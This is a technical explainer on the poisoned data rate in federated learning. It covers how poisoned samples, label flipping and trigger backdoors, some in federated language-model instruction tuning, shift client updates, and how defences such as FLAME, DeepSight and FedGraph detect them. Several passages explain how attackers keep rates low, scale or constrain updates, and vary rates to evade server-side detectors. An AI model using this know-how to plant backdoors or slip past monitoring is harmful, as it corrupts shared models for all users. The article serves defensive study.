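# The poisoned data rate in federated learning: how the share of poisoned samples affects detection and attack strength

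## Background: federated training, poisoning and how an attack's effect is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where people's photos and typed messages are good training data but are often too private or too large to upload. Each party is called a client and can be a phone or a whole hospital. A central server coordinates the training, and clients send it changes to the model rather than their data.

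The server cannot look at a client's data, so it cannot check whether someone has tampered with it. In a poisoning attack, an attacker corrupts what some clients contribute, which makes the shared model that everyone uses go wrong.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server picks some clients and sends them the current global model, which for present purposes is just a long list of numbers, $G_t$. Client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples and ends up with a slightly different list, $W_k$. Its update is the difference between the two:

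$$u_k = W_k - G_t$$

The server averages the updates it receives, adds the average to the global model and starts the next round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the common template and lists optional additions to the averaging step, including secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no single client's update.

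The averaging rule of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging or FedAvg, gives each client a weight proportional to the size of its dataset. If $S$ is the set of clients taking part in the round, then

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S} n_j}\, u_k$$

Many security papers use equal weights instead. With $m$ clients in the round,

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k \in S} u_k$$

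In both versions the weights sum to one, so averaging the returned models $W_k$ directly would give the same result. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), a paper on defending against backdoors, uses equal weights because a malicious client could overstate the size of its dataset to gain more influence. The choice makes a moderate difference in a small federation. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), a tutorial study that supplies the running example below, simulates ten clients holding between 1,015 and 1,890 examples each. Weighting by size gives the smallest client about 7% of the average and the largest about 14%, while equal weighting would give each client 10%.

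Size weighting also gives every training example the same weight in the combined update, whichever client holds it, if each client takes exactly one gradient step over all its data. With learning rate $\eta$, client $k$'s update is $-\eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is the mean gradient over its $n_k$ examples. Multiplying each update by $n_k$, summing, and dividing by the total number of examples gives $-\eta$ times the mean gradient over all clients' examples pooled together. Under equal weights, an example on client $k$ counts for $1/(m\,n_k)$, so examples on small clients count for more.

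In practice, clients take many steps before they report, so the exact equivalence with pooled training no longer holds and averaging might not work. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images, for 240 steps each. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network. FedAvg meets this condition because every client in a round starts from $G_t$.

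### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

Cross-device training runs on phones and similar devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical population at a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in each round, and training a model takes about 500 to 10,000 rounds. Most devices will take part once or never. Cross-silo training joins organisations such as banks or hospitals. There are usually 2 to 100 of them, and generally all take part in every round.

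An attacker with a single client has much more influence among hospitals than among phones. A phone may contribute only once, to an average over hundreds or thousands of updates, while one hospital among ten supplies roughly a tenth of the average every time. Experiments tend to resemble the hospital setting even when they are meant to represent phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier work on damaging federated models used 50 to 100 clients, all taking part. It also found that leading attacks assumed that the attacker controlled up to a quarter of the clients, which would be 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations.

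Client datasets also differ. They are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each looks like a random draw from the pooled data, and Avent and colleagues say that this almost never holds in practice. Some clients have far more data than others, and some hold far more of one class than of the others. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's ten-class federation, for example, drawings of the sun make up 35% of one client's data and smiley faces make up 39% of another's. People may also label the same thing differently. When data are non-IID, honest clients' updates point in different directions, so the server cannot conclude from one odd update that the client is malicious.

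### What the attacker changes

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training examples, and the client then trains on them normally. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's training or its update and can, for example, multiply the update by ten before sending it.

A model poisoner can send any update that data poisoning can produce, as well as updates that no dataset could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function $\max(x, y)$, whose derivative with respect to either input is 0 or 1 whatever the data, so data poisoning can't yield a gradient of 50 there, but a model poisoner can submit one directly. Model poisoning requires breaking into the device, which is expensive, so they judge that a realistic attacker could reach up to about 0.1% of clients in a cross-device system with data poisoning and only about 0.01% with model poisoning.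 These figures rest on surveys and expert discussion and are best read as orders of magnitude.

The poisoned data rate is the fraction of one client's training set that the attacker has poisoned. It is a parameter of data poisoning, but it also applies to model poisoning, because attackers who manipulate the training usually train on poisoned examples as well.

### What the attacker wants

Perifanis and Pavlidis's model sorts small black-and-white doodles into ten classes, including circle and donut. An attacker could have several goals in attacking it.

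In label flipping, the attacker relabels ordinary drawings of circles as donuts without changing the images, hoping that the trained model will classify ordinary circles as donuts. If this works, the error affects anyone who draws a circle and needs no special trigger.

A backdoor needs a trigger, which here is a fixed patch of 32 white pixels. The attacker paints it into the bottom-right corner of some drawings of other classes and labels those drawings as donuts. The attacker wants the finished model to classify any drawing with the patch as a donut and otherwise behave normally. A trigger can also be a natural feature. Avent and colleagues describe such "semantic" backdoors, as when a model classifies every green car as a bird.

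An untargeted attack is cruder and aims to make the model worse overall. The attacker might give random wrong labels to doodles of every class, with no preference about which mistakes the model makes as a result.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Avent and colleagues treat "targeted attack" and "backdoor attack" as the same thing, while Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish them. "Label flipping" can also mean random relabelling, as it does in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026). By the definitions used here, that paper's label-flipping experiment measures untargeted damage.

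### Measuring the effect

Main-task accuracy is the percentage of ordinary, unattacked test inputs that the model gets right. The effect of an untargeted attack is the drop in this accuracy. A small drop can go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

For the other aims, main-task accuracy is a poor guide. Khan and Abusaqer trained simple classifiers on handwritten digits, on one machine with no federation. Random wrong labels on 20% of the training images lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about 7 percentage points but a random forest's by less than one, so accuracy is not a reliable sign of even crude damage. A backdoor in 20% of the images lowered logistic regression's accuracy by only a quarter of a point, yet the trigger worked on 98.8% of test images. Similarly, when all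 ten clients of the doodle model poisoned a fifth of their data, the patch succeeded on 54.71% of drawings, while main-task accuracy fell only from 97.64% to 96.84%.

Label flipping falls in between, because the accuracy lost depends on the attacked class's share of the test set. When Perifanis and Pavlidis relabelled every circle in the federation, the model classified 97.8% of test circles as donuts. Circles make up a tenth of the test set, so the attack should lower accuracy by 9.78 points, and the measured drop was 9.70. With a hundred equally common classes, an equally successful attack would have lowered accuracy by about one point.

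The attack success rate (ASR) measures what the attacker was after:

$$\text{ASR} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{attacked test inputs that receive the attacker's output}}{\text{all attacked test inputs}}$$

For the flipping attack, the attacked inputs are the 500 ordinary circles in the test set. For the backdoor, they are the 4,500 test drawings that are not donuts, each with the patch added. Real donuts are excluded because even a model unaffected by the patch would label most of them as donuts. With ten equal classes, including them would make the backdoor appear to succeed on almost 10% of the inputs even if it had no effect.

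Definitions also vary in smaller ways. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) counts an output as a success only if the model assigns it a probability above 0.85. Some papers on label flipping report the recall of the attacked class, which is the percentage of its members that the model still classifies correctly. If the attacker wants circles labelled as donuts, recall also falls when the model labels a circle as a cloud, so recall is not simply 100% minus the ASR.

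### Why the background rate matters

A model that was never poisoned still makes some of the mistakes an attacker wants. The background rate is the ASR measured on such a model. For the doodles, it is 0.60% for circles classified as donuts (3 of 500 drawings) and 0.42% for the patch.

The background rate can be far larger. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) trained an unpoisoned federated model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 1,000 test images in each of ten classes. The model mistook 200 dogs for cats, 56 automobiles for trucks and 16 airplanes for birds, so the background rates for those three flips are 20%, 5.6% and 1.6%. An ASR of 20% would therefore be no evidence of an effect if the attack was dog to cat, but would be an effect of more than 18 points if it was airplane to bird.

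Some triggers raise the background rate further. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) uses faint image perturbations, computed with a second network, that push a classifier towards the chosen class even without poisoning. They fooled an unpoisoned classifier between 41% and 76% of the time, depending on which network had computed them. The table lists two of these results, with 1% of the training set poisoned, alongside the doodle attacks with three malicious clients out of ten.

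| Attack | ASR, unpoisoned model | ASR, poisoned model | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles relabelled as donuts | 0.60% | 12.60% | 12.00 |
| White patch in the corner | 0.42% | 21.87% | 21.45 |
| Perturbation computed with EfficientNet-B0 | 40.89% | 81.57% | 40.68 |
| Perturbation computed with PreResNet18 | 75.52% | 96.52% | 21.00 |

The final ASR alone is not enough to work out how much the poisoning contributed. The second and fourth rows have final ASRs of 97% and 22%, yet poisoning added about the same number of points in both. The gains differ more as a share of the points available. The attack that reached 97% started from 75.52%, so poisoning could add at most 24.48 points, and it added 86% of them. With the patch, it added about 22% of the points available.

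Small effects are also hard to distinguish from chance. With one malicious client out of ten, the patch worked on 0.73% of the drawings against a background of 0.42%, or 33 drawings instead of 19. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once, so the difference of 14 drawings could come from a weak backdoor or from ordinary variation between training runs. Telling which would require repeated runs of both the poisoned and the clean model.

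An attacker who poisons only a few samples risks a low reading like this one. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of federated learning, cites evidence that averaging can dilute poisoned data until the attack largely fails, and that heavier poisoning makes a client's update easier to pick out. How much of a client's data must an attacker poison to lift the averaged model above its background rate, and how much can they poison before the update exposes the client?

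## What the poisoned data rate measures, and the quantities it is confused with

In *FLAME*, Nguyen and colleagues give the poisoned data rate an exact form. If client $k$ trains on $n_k$ samples in all, including $b_k$ poisoned ones, its rate is

$$r_k = \frac{b_k}{n_k}$$

A client with 500 samples, 50 of them poisoned, has a poisoned data rate of 10%. *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula and adds that attackers often keep the rate low so that the poisoned model stays close to the models from honest clients and escapes detection.

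The rate does not measure how many other clients the attacker has reached, how large the dataset is or how long the client trains on it. Papers on poisoning report several other quantities that sound similar and are easy to confuse.

### Five quantities in one example

In this example, 100 clients hold 500 samples each. This scale is common; *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 among 100 clients. An attacker compromises five clients and poisons 10% of the data on each, or 50 samples per compromised client. In the table, $w_k$ is the weight the server gives client $k$ in the average.

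| Quantity | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data rate | $r_k = b_k / n_k$, for one client | 10% |
| Compromised-client share | compromised clients ÷ all clients | 5% |
| Poison count | $\sum_k b_k$ | 250 |
| Overall poisoned share | $\sum_k w_k r_k$ | 0.5% |
| Poisoned share of one class | poisoned samples of that class ÷ all samples of that class | 5% |

The last row assumes ten equally common classes and an attacker who relabels images of only one of them, so 250 of that class's 5,000 images have the wrong label.

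When the server weights clients by size, $w_k = n_k / \sum_j n_j$. The $n_k$ then cancels, and the overall share is simply the fraction of all training data that is poisoned:

$$\sum_k w_k r_k = \frac{\sum_k b_k}{\sum_j n_j}$$

With equal weights, the overall share is the plain mean of the clients' rates, which can differ from that fraction if some clients hold more data than others. Often every compromised client has the same rate $r$. If those clients have a combined weight $W$, the overall share is $W \times r$. When clients are of equal size, $W$ is the share of clients that are compromised, so the example gives 5% × 10% = 0.5%.

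When clients hold different amounts of data, $W$ must be calculated from their actual weights. In one run of Perifanis and Pavlidis's doodle federation, three of the ten clients were malicious and put the trigger on 20% of their samples. Those three clients held 34.3% of the data, so the true overall share of poisoned samples was 6.8% (843 of 12,310), compared with the 6% obtained by multiplying the 30% share of clients by 20%.

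The one-class share matters mostly for label flipping, and it can differ widely from the other measures. When all ten doodle clients relabelled every circle, they changed 1,381 drawings, which was 11% of the data but 100% of the circles. In another run, five malicious clients held 50.1% of all the data but only 21.4% of the circles. The group of three held 64.3% of the circles, and only that group raised the attack above its background rate. Class sizes also cap the poisoned data rate. If a client has 500 images spread evenly over ten classes, an attacker who flips a single class can poison at most 50 of them, or 10%.

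For a backdoor, it is more natural to measure the rate within the target class. If the attacker in the example puts a trigger on 250 images from other classes and gives them all the target label, 5,250 images then carry that label and 4.8% of them are poisoned.

### The same overall share at different rates

The attacker could place the same 250 poisoned samples differently.

| Compromised clients | Poisoned data rate on each | Poisoned samples on each | Poison count | Overall share |
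|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 250 | 250 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 50 | 250 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 1% | 5 | 250 | 0.5% |

The compromised-client share and the poisoned data rate each change by a factor of 50 and cancel out. The poison count stays fixed only because the total amount of data does. If every client had 5,000 samples, five clients at a 10% rate would still give an overall share of 0.5%, but with 2,500 poisoned samples. (Which of the two matters more, the share or the count, is a question for the evidence from centrally trained models.)

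Such trade-offs also appear in published experiments. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained spam and malware detectors, varying both the fraction of manipulated clients and the fraction of samples mislabelled at each of those clients. Three of their settings give an overall share of about 10%: 10% of clients with all their samples mislabelled, 40% with 25% mislabelled, and 100% with 10% mislabelled.

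These shares are averages over the whole population. When the server samples clients, the share varies from round to round. As Hao and colleagues point out, the number of compromised clients in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Suppose the server draws 10 of the 100 clients each round. The long-run average share is the same with one, five or fifty compromised clients, but the individual rounds differ. With one compromised client, 90% of rounds contain no poison, and the other 10% have an overall share of 5%. With five, 58% of rounds are clean, and a round with exactly one compromised client has a share of 1%. With fifty, only about one round in 1,700 is clean, and the share is usually near 0.5%.

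Some experiments deliberately include malicious clients in each round instead of selecting all participants at random. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied a backdoor in which each of several clients trains on one piece of the trigger. Their image experiments had 100 clients, four of them malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. For the attacks spread over many rounds, they included all four attackers in every round, so compromised clients made up 4% of the population but 40% of the clients whose updates the server averaged. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed nineteen studies of backdoors spread across several clients and found that most report only the compromised share of the population.

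### One name, several meanings

"Poison ratio" has at least three meanings in this literature. Xie and colleagues use it for the fraction of backdoored samples in each training batch, which ranges from 5 in 64 to 20 in 64 depending on the dataset. Hao and colleagues use it for the fraction of clients that the attacker controls, with a default of 0.3. Bi and colleagues use "poisoning ratio" for the fraction of a manipulated client's samples that are poisoned, which is the poisoned data rate. In *FLAME*, Nguyen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling the client fraction the "poisoned model rate".

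Comparing these numbers directly can be badly misleading. Xie and colleagues' setting for handwritten digits, 20 poisoned samples in 64, is a rate of 0.31, which looks almost identical to Hao and colleagues' 0.3. But Xie and colleagues' rate applies only to the data on four clients out of 100, so the overall poisoned share is about 1.25% across the population, or 12.5% within a round that contains all four attackers. Hao and colleagues' 0.3 is the share of clients compromised, 30 out of 100, and because those clients' samples are replaced with backdoored ones, the overall poisoned share is about 30%. A chart that plotted both attacks at 0.3 would hide a 24-fold difference in the overall share of poisoned data, or a 2.4-fold difference counting only the rounds under attack.

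The fraction of each batch that is poisoned is similar to the poisoned data rate, but not identical. For CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues' attackers poisoned 5 images per batch of 64, or 7.8%, and made six passes over their data per round. If the attacker fixes the poisoned images in advance, 7.8% of the dataset is also poisoned. If the attacker instead picks five images at random for every batch, each pass still contains 7.8% poisoned images, but about 39% of the dataset will have carried the trigger at least once after six passes.

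Some papers report the poisoned data rate inconsistently or not at all. Lian and colleagues found one that gives its poison fraction as 0.5 in a table and 10% in the text, and the conference submission and final version of *DBA* list different poison ratios. Other studies in their review omit the absolute number of poisoned samples or the default rate. Lian and colleagues recommend reporting the number of attackers, the malicious updates submitted, the poisoned samples used to produce them, the updates' total weight in the averages and the number of trigger pixels.

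The trigger pixels are on that list because the poisoned data rate counts every poisoned sample equally, however potent it is. Four clients that each train on a quarter of the trigger can have the same rate as four clients that each use all of it, but their samples contain only a quarter as many trigger pixels. An experimenter cannot match both the rate and the pixels, so to equalise the pixels, Lian and colleagues had to put the full trigger on a quarter as many samples, which cuts the rate to a quarter.

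The poisoned data rate also doesn't measure how clients train. When training on handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues' attackers made ten passes over their data per round, while honest clients made one. In some experiments, the attackers also multiplied their updates by 100. Neither choice changes the poisoned data rate or the overall share, so attacks with equal rates may not be comparable if clients train differently or scale their updates.

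### False sizes, added samples and unwitting holders

FedAvg weights clients by the dataset sizes they report, which the server cannot check. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a "weight attack" that exploits this, for example by having malicious clients with ordinary amounts of data claim far more. Suppose the five compromised clients in the running example claim 5,000 samples each instead of 500. Their combined weight rises from 5% to 25,000/72,500, or about 34%, and the overall share rises from 0.5% to 3.4%. Their poisoned data rate is still 10%, the poison count is still 250, and poisoned samples still make up 0.5% of the actual data. To describe what reaches the model, the formula must therefore use the weights the server applies as $w_k$, whether or not they match the true sizes.

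An unreliable client can corrupt both its contribution and how the server processes it, a problem that *Federated Learning* (2021), a review from a signal-processing perspective, describes as unique to federated learning. A client that lies about the size of its dataset is also doing more than pure data poisoning.

Weighting clients equally removes the incentive to lie about dataset size, but it gives small clients more influence relative to their data. If the five compromised clients held only 50 samples each, a 10% rate would mean 25 poisoned samples in total, or 0.05% of all the data, but the overall share under equal weights would still be 0.5%.

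*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) handles uneven sizes by defining the corrupted fraction as either the share of clients under attack or the share of all samples those clients hold, whichever is larger. For the three malicious doodle clients, this fraction is 34.3%. If clients report their sizes truthfully, it is an upper bound on the overall poisoned share under either weighting rule. The bound is often very loose because it counts every sample on a compromised client as poisoned.

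It also matters whether the attacker adds poisoned samples or substitutes them for clean ones. Perifanis and Pavlidis substituted, so each client's dataset kept its size. *FLAME* describes an attacker who adds data, and the added samples count in the denominator. Adding 50 poisoned samples to 500 clean ones therefore gives a rate of 50/550, or 9.1%. In general, an attacker who starts with $n$ clean samples and wants a rate $r$ must add

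$$a = \frac{r}{1-r}\, n$$

An attacker who adds poisoned samples to 500 clean ones needs about 56 to reach a 10% rate. A 50% rate takes 500, which doubles the dataset. The rate cannot reach 100%, however many samples the attacker adds.

The difference between substituting and adding poisoned samples matters mainly at high rates, partly because added samples also raise the client's weight under FedAvg. In the set-up with one compromised client at a 50% rate, substitution leaves the client with 1% of the weight and makes the overall poisoned share 0.5%. Addition gives the client 1,000 of 50,500 samples, so its weight is about 2% and the overall share about 1%. The client also keeps all 500 of its clean samples under addition, compared with 250 under substitution.

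Finally, a client can hold poisoned data without being malicious. Bi and colleagues consider a federation of security companies that work together under contract. They think it unlikely that such a company would attack its partners, but all of the companies might have collected data that someone else had tampered with, so they tested the setting in which every client has a poisoned data rate of 10%.

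The poisoned data rate and the overall share apply here unchanged because they do not depend on who did the poisoning or who knows about it. The compromised-client share is 100% if it counts clients with corrupted data, but zero if it counts clients under an attacker's control. *FLAME* assumes an attacker who fully controls fewer than half of the clients. Neither value fits that threat model well, because 100% leaves no honest majority and zero leaves no attack to defend against. The small example would also have poisoned data on every client if its 250 poisoned samples were spread evenly over all 100 clients, at two or three each.

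## Why a higher poisoned data rate is easier to detect

A client can look for poison in its own training data, the server can look for it by comparing the updates clients send (unless secure aggregation hides them), and anyone who has the finished model can test its behaviour. A higher poisoned data rate makes poison easier to find in the data and in the updates, but it has much less effect on the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is the most common test.

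### In the data

If someone inspects $m$ randomly chosen samples from a large dataset with poisoned data rate $r$, the chance that at least one is poisoned is $1-(1-r)^m$. For 30 samples, this chance is 96% at a rate of 10% but only 26% at 1%. The person must also recognise the poison, and may miss a faint perturbation even if they would notice a circle labelled "donut".

Label counts can also reveal an attack. Suppose a client has 50 drawings in each of ten classes, including donuts. If an attacker poisons 10% of the client's data by adding a trigger to 50 drawings from other classes and relabeling them as donuts, the client ends up with 100 donuts. At a 1% rate it would have 55, which could easily be chance.

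These checks need an honest person or program at the client, so they suit cases where the poison came from outside. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes a defence for federated instruction tuning, in which clients jointly train a language model on example requests and answers. The defence targets poison that malicious users have slipped into clients' data, and it identified 92% to 100% of the poisoned samples. Finding individual samples also saves clean data, because a server that instead rejects the whole update from a client with a 10% poisoned data rate loses the 90% of that client's samples that are clean.

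### In the model's behaviour

Backdoors such as the doodle patch barely lower main-task accuracy because the trigger separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones. A network can learn to label drawings with a white patch as "donut" with little effect on how it classifies other drawings. An ordinary test set contains no patches, so it never activates the backdoor.

In *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025), six backdoor attacks succeeded on roughly 90% to 95% of triggered images, yet none lowered main-task accuracy by as much as two percentage points. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) found that when poisoned samples were spread evenly over all clients, raising the poisoned data rate lowered main-task accuracy only marginally, even as the backdoor's success rate rose to about 95%.

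In label flipping, by contrast, no trigger marks the relabelled samples, so they directly contradict the clean ones, and the client's own model does worse on ordinary inputs as their number grows. *BRFID* (2026) reports this for a network-intrusion detector with three clients, one of them malicious. The attacker's own model steadily lost validation accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. The combined model's accuracy varied by at most 0.02 percentage points because it was a forest of decision trees that vote, and the honest clients' 200 trees outvoted the attacker's 100. A server with some labelled test data could therefore catch the attacker by testing each client's model separately, but not by testing the combined one.

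The server can't directly measure a backdoor's attack success rate, because only the attacker knows the trigger. In *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), the server instead feeds 20,000 random inputs to each client's model and to the global model, and compares the probabilities that the two assign to each label. Training on many samples with one label tends to raise that label's probability on every input, even a meaningless one. This trace, too, is strongest at a high poisoned data rate, when the target label dominates the client's data.

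### In the update

The effect on the update is easiest to derive for a client that takes a single gradient step over all its data. Let $c$ be the update it would send if all its samples were clean, and $q$ the update if all of them were poisoned. The mean gradient over a mixed dataset is the weighted average of the clean and poisoned mean gradients, so the client sends

$$u(r) = (1-r)\,c + r\,q = c + r\,(q-c)$$

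Its distance from the clean update is therefore

$$\lVert u(r) - c \rVert = r\,\lVert q - c \rVert$$

Doubling the rate doubles the distance. (This assumes that the client's remaining clean samples are typical of the ones the attacker replaced.)

In *FLAME*, Nguyen and colleagues define stealth by such a distance. Besides behaving normally on inputs without the trigger, a poisoned model $W'$ must satisfy

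$$\text{dist}(W, W') < \tau$$

where $W$ is a benign model and $\tau$ is the smallest difference that the server's detector can pick out. Both models started the round from the same global model, so the distance between them equals the distance between their updates. For one gradient step, the condition becomes

$$r < \frac{\tau}{\lVert q-c \rVert}$$

The highest rate that stays hidden depends on the detector and on how different the poisoned samples' gradients are from the clean ones, so it varies between federations and even within one training run. Nguyen and colleagues found on three datasets that honest updates get shorter as training goes on. If the model has not yet learned the trigger, poisoned samples still produce large errors, so their gradient $q$ can become much longer than the clean gradient $c$, and the same rate then changes the update's direction more.

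For example, suppose $q$ is at right angles to $c$. If the two are equally long, a 10% rate turns the update by 6° and a 50% rate turns it by 45°. If $q$ is five times as long as $c$, a 10% rate turns the update by 29° but lengthens it by only 3%.

Nguyen and colleagues sort backdoored models by how they deviate from benign ones:

- Some point in an unusual direction but have an ordinary length. A high poisoned data rate or many passes over the local data can cause this.
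- Some point in nearly the right direction but are far too long, because the attacker has multiplied the update to give it more influence.
- Some are unusual in neither respect. An attacker can produce these by constraining the training or scaling the update down.

If an attacker only poisons data, changing the poisoned data rate mostly changes the direction of the update. If the attacker also multiplies the update by ten, it becomes ten times longer without changing direction. A low rate can't hide that extra length, even though it can keep the direction ordinary.

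### Hiding among honest clients

The server never sees $c$. It can only compare a client with other clients, whose updates differ from one another even without an attack. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of honest updates along the direction of $q-c$. What matters for detection is then the ratio

$$\frac{r\,\lVert q-c \rVert}{s}$$

Suppose $\lVert q-c \rVert$ is ten times $s$. A 10% rate then shifts the update by one standard deviation. If honest updates follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest clients lie at least that far out in the same direction. A server that flags updates three standard deviations out would typically catch this attacker only at rates above 30%. If the clients' data are more uneven and $s$ doubles, this minimum rate rises to 60%. Non-IID data therefore make the attacker harder to detect, and a server that lowers its threshold to compensate will reject more honest clients.

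The server does not know the direction of $q-c$ either. If it measures only the total distance from the average update, the shift mixes with natural variation in every other direction. Let $S$ be the typical total distance for an honest client. If the poisoned shift is unrelated to the client's own peculiarities, its typical distance is about

$$\sqrt{S^2 + r^2\lVert q-c \rVert^2}$$

When $S$ equals $\lVert q-c \rVert$, a client with a 10% poisoned data rate is only 0.5% more distant than an honest one, while a client with a 50% rate is 12% more distant. Lin and colleagues score each layer of the network separately to try to recover some of the lost signal, since joining all the layers into one long vector can hide a difference in a single layer.

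Nguyen and colleagues tested how far uneven data can weaken detection by giving each client a growing share of images from one class. At the extreme, their filter no longer detected the poisoned models, though a later step of their defence, which adds noise, still kept the backdoor from working. The attackers in this test had also constrained their training, so the poisoned data rate alone does not explain why the filter missed their models.

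Several attackers are easier to spot together. Their poisoned samples push their updates in a similar direction, while the differences between honest clients are more haphazard. If nine attackers each shift by one standard deviation, none of them is remarkable alone, but their average lies three standard errors out. The server does not know which nine clients to average, so it has to look for groups that agree suspiciously well. Under the assumptions above, the correlation between two attackers' deviations from the average honest update is

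$$\frac{r^2\lVert q-c \rVert^2}{S^2 + r^2\lVert q-c \rVert^2}$$

When $S = \lVert q-c \rVert$, the resemblance is 1% at a 10% poisoned data rate and 20% at a 50% rate. At low rates it grows with the square of the rate, so halving the rate cuts it by about three quarters.

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases a defence on this resemblance. Ten clients fine-tune a language model, and the server links any two whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each client by its position in the resulting network and rejects those that don't fit the majority. In one example, the four attackers are all linked to one another, while the six honest clients have no links.

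The defence detected a lone attacker in only 30% to 40% of cases, depending on the attack. Detection rose to 80% to 90% with two attackers, and was 92.5% to 100% in the main experiment, which had up to four. It did not always rise with the number of attackers. With three, it was 73% to 80% for four of the attacks but only 17% for the fifth. The results for a lone attacker are all multiples of 10%, so they may rest on as few as ten trials each.

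This defence's average detection rate was 98% when clients' data differed slightly, 92% when the data was IID, and 85% when it differed most. One possible reason for the lower rate with IID data is that honest clients with the same kind of data also agree closely with one another, so close agreement is less suspicious.

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks, found that malicious updates tend to point in different directions when the attackers hold different datasets. Using different poisoned data rates can also make the updates less alike, as Nguyen and colleagues showed by assigning rates at random.

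Comparing updates may not help at all if every client has poisoned data. Let $f$ be the compromised clients' share of the average, and suppose each has the same poisoned data rate $r$. Their updates pull the average towards themselves, so their shift away from it is only $(1-f)\,r\,\lVert q-c \rVert$. If half the clients are compromised, half the shift remains. If all of them are compromised, as in the contaminated federation that Bi and colleagues studied, the systematic difference disappears, however high the rate is.

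### When distance stops being proportional to the rate

The formula for $u(r)$ is exact for one gradient step, but clients usually take many. Each step still splits into a clean and a poisoned part. After the first step, however, the client computes gradients on a model the poison has already changed, so the sum of the steps is no longer proportional to $r$.

A toy model shows what can happen. Suppose that a single weight $b$ controls the response to the trigger. It starts at 0, the poisoned samples pull it towards 1 with a squared-error loss, and the clean samples do not affect it. With learning rate $\eta$, each step covers a fraction $\eta r$ of the remaining distance, so after $T$ steps

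$$b_T = 1 - (1-\eta r)^T$$

The table gives the change in the weight for $\eta = 0.1$.

| Local steps | Rate 1% | Rate 10% | Rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.401 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.634 | 0.994 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After one step, a 50% poisoned data rate has moved the weight five times as far as a 10% rate. After 1,000 steps, both rates have moved it to its final value, so cutting the rate from 50% to 10% no longer makes the update stand out less. A 1% rate over 1,000 steps moves the weight about as far as a 10% rate over 100 steps, which is why many local epochs can produce the same unusual update angle as a high rate. Real networks are more complicated because clean samples affect the same weights, and long local training also makes honest clients' updates differ more from one another.

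The poisoned part can also fade. If the global model already has most of the backdoor, $b$ starts the round near 1 and the client has little left to change. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a rise, a peak and a decay. They write an affected client's update as

$$\Delta \approx (1-\lambda')\,\Delta^{\text{task}} + \lambda'\,\Delta^{\text{bd}} + \epsilon$$

where $\Delta^{\text{task}}$ comes from the ordinary task, $\Delta^{\text{bd}}$ from the backdoor, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The weight $\lambda'$ is the effective contribution of the poisoned data, which need not equal the poisoned data rate. Once the model has learned the trigger, its loss on the poisoned samples is close to zero and $\Delta^{\text{bd}}$ shrinks, so the update looks much like a clean one even though the client's data have not changed. They measured this pattern in their own training runs, using their knowledge of which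 clients held poison to estimate the backdoor's direction. A server would not have that knowledge.

### Traces of a dominant label

Rieger and colleagues look for unusually uniform training labels, a more specific sign than distance. They reason that a weakly trained backdoor will have little effect after the server limits the length of updates and averages them, so a successful attacker needs a high poisoned data rate. But a high rate fills the data with the target label. In their word-prediction example, the attacker wants the model to follow "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". At a 50% rate, half of the training labels come from that five-word sentence, even though the vocabulary contains 50,000 words.

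The server cannot see the labels, but it can estimate their frequencies from the network's last layer, which has one neuron for each label. Training on a sample changes the neuron for that sample's label most, so neurons for frequent labels accumulate larger changes. For each label $i$, the server adds up the absolute changes to the neuron's bias $b_i$ and its incoming weights $w_{i,h}$, then converts the totals into shares:

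$$E_i = |\Delta b_i| + \sum_h |\Delta w_{i,h}|, \qquad C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

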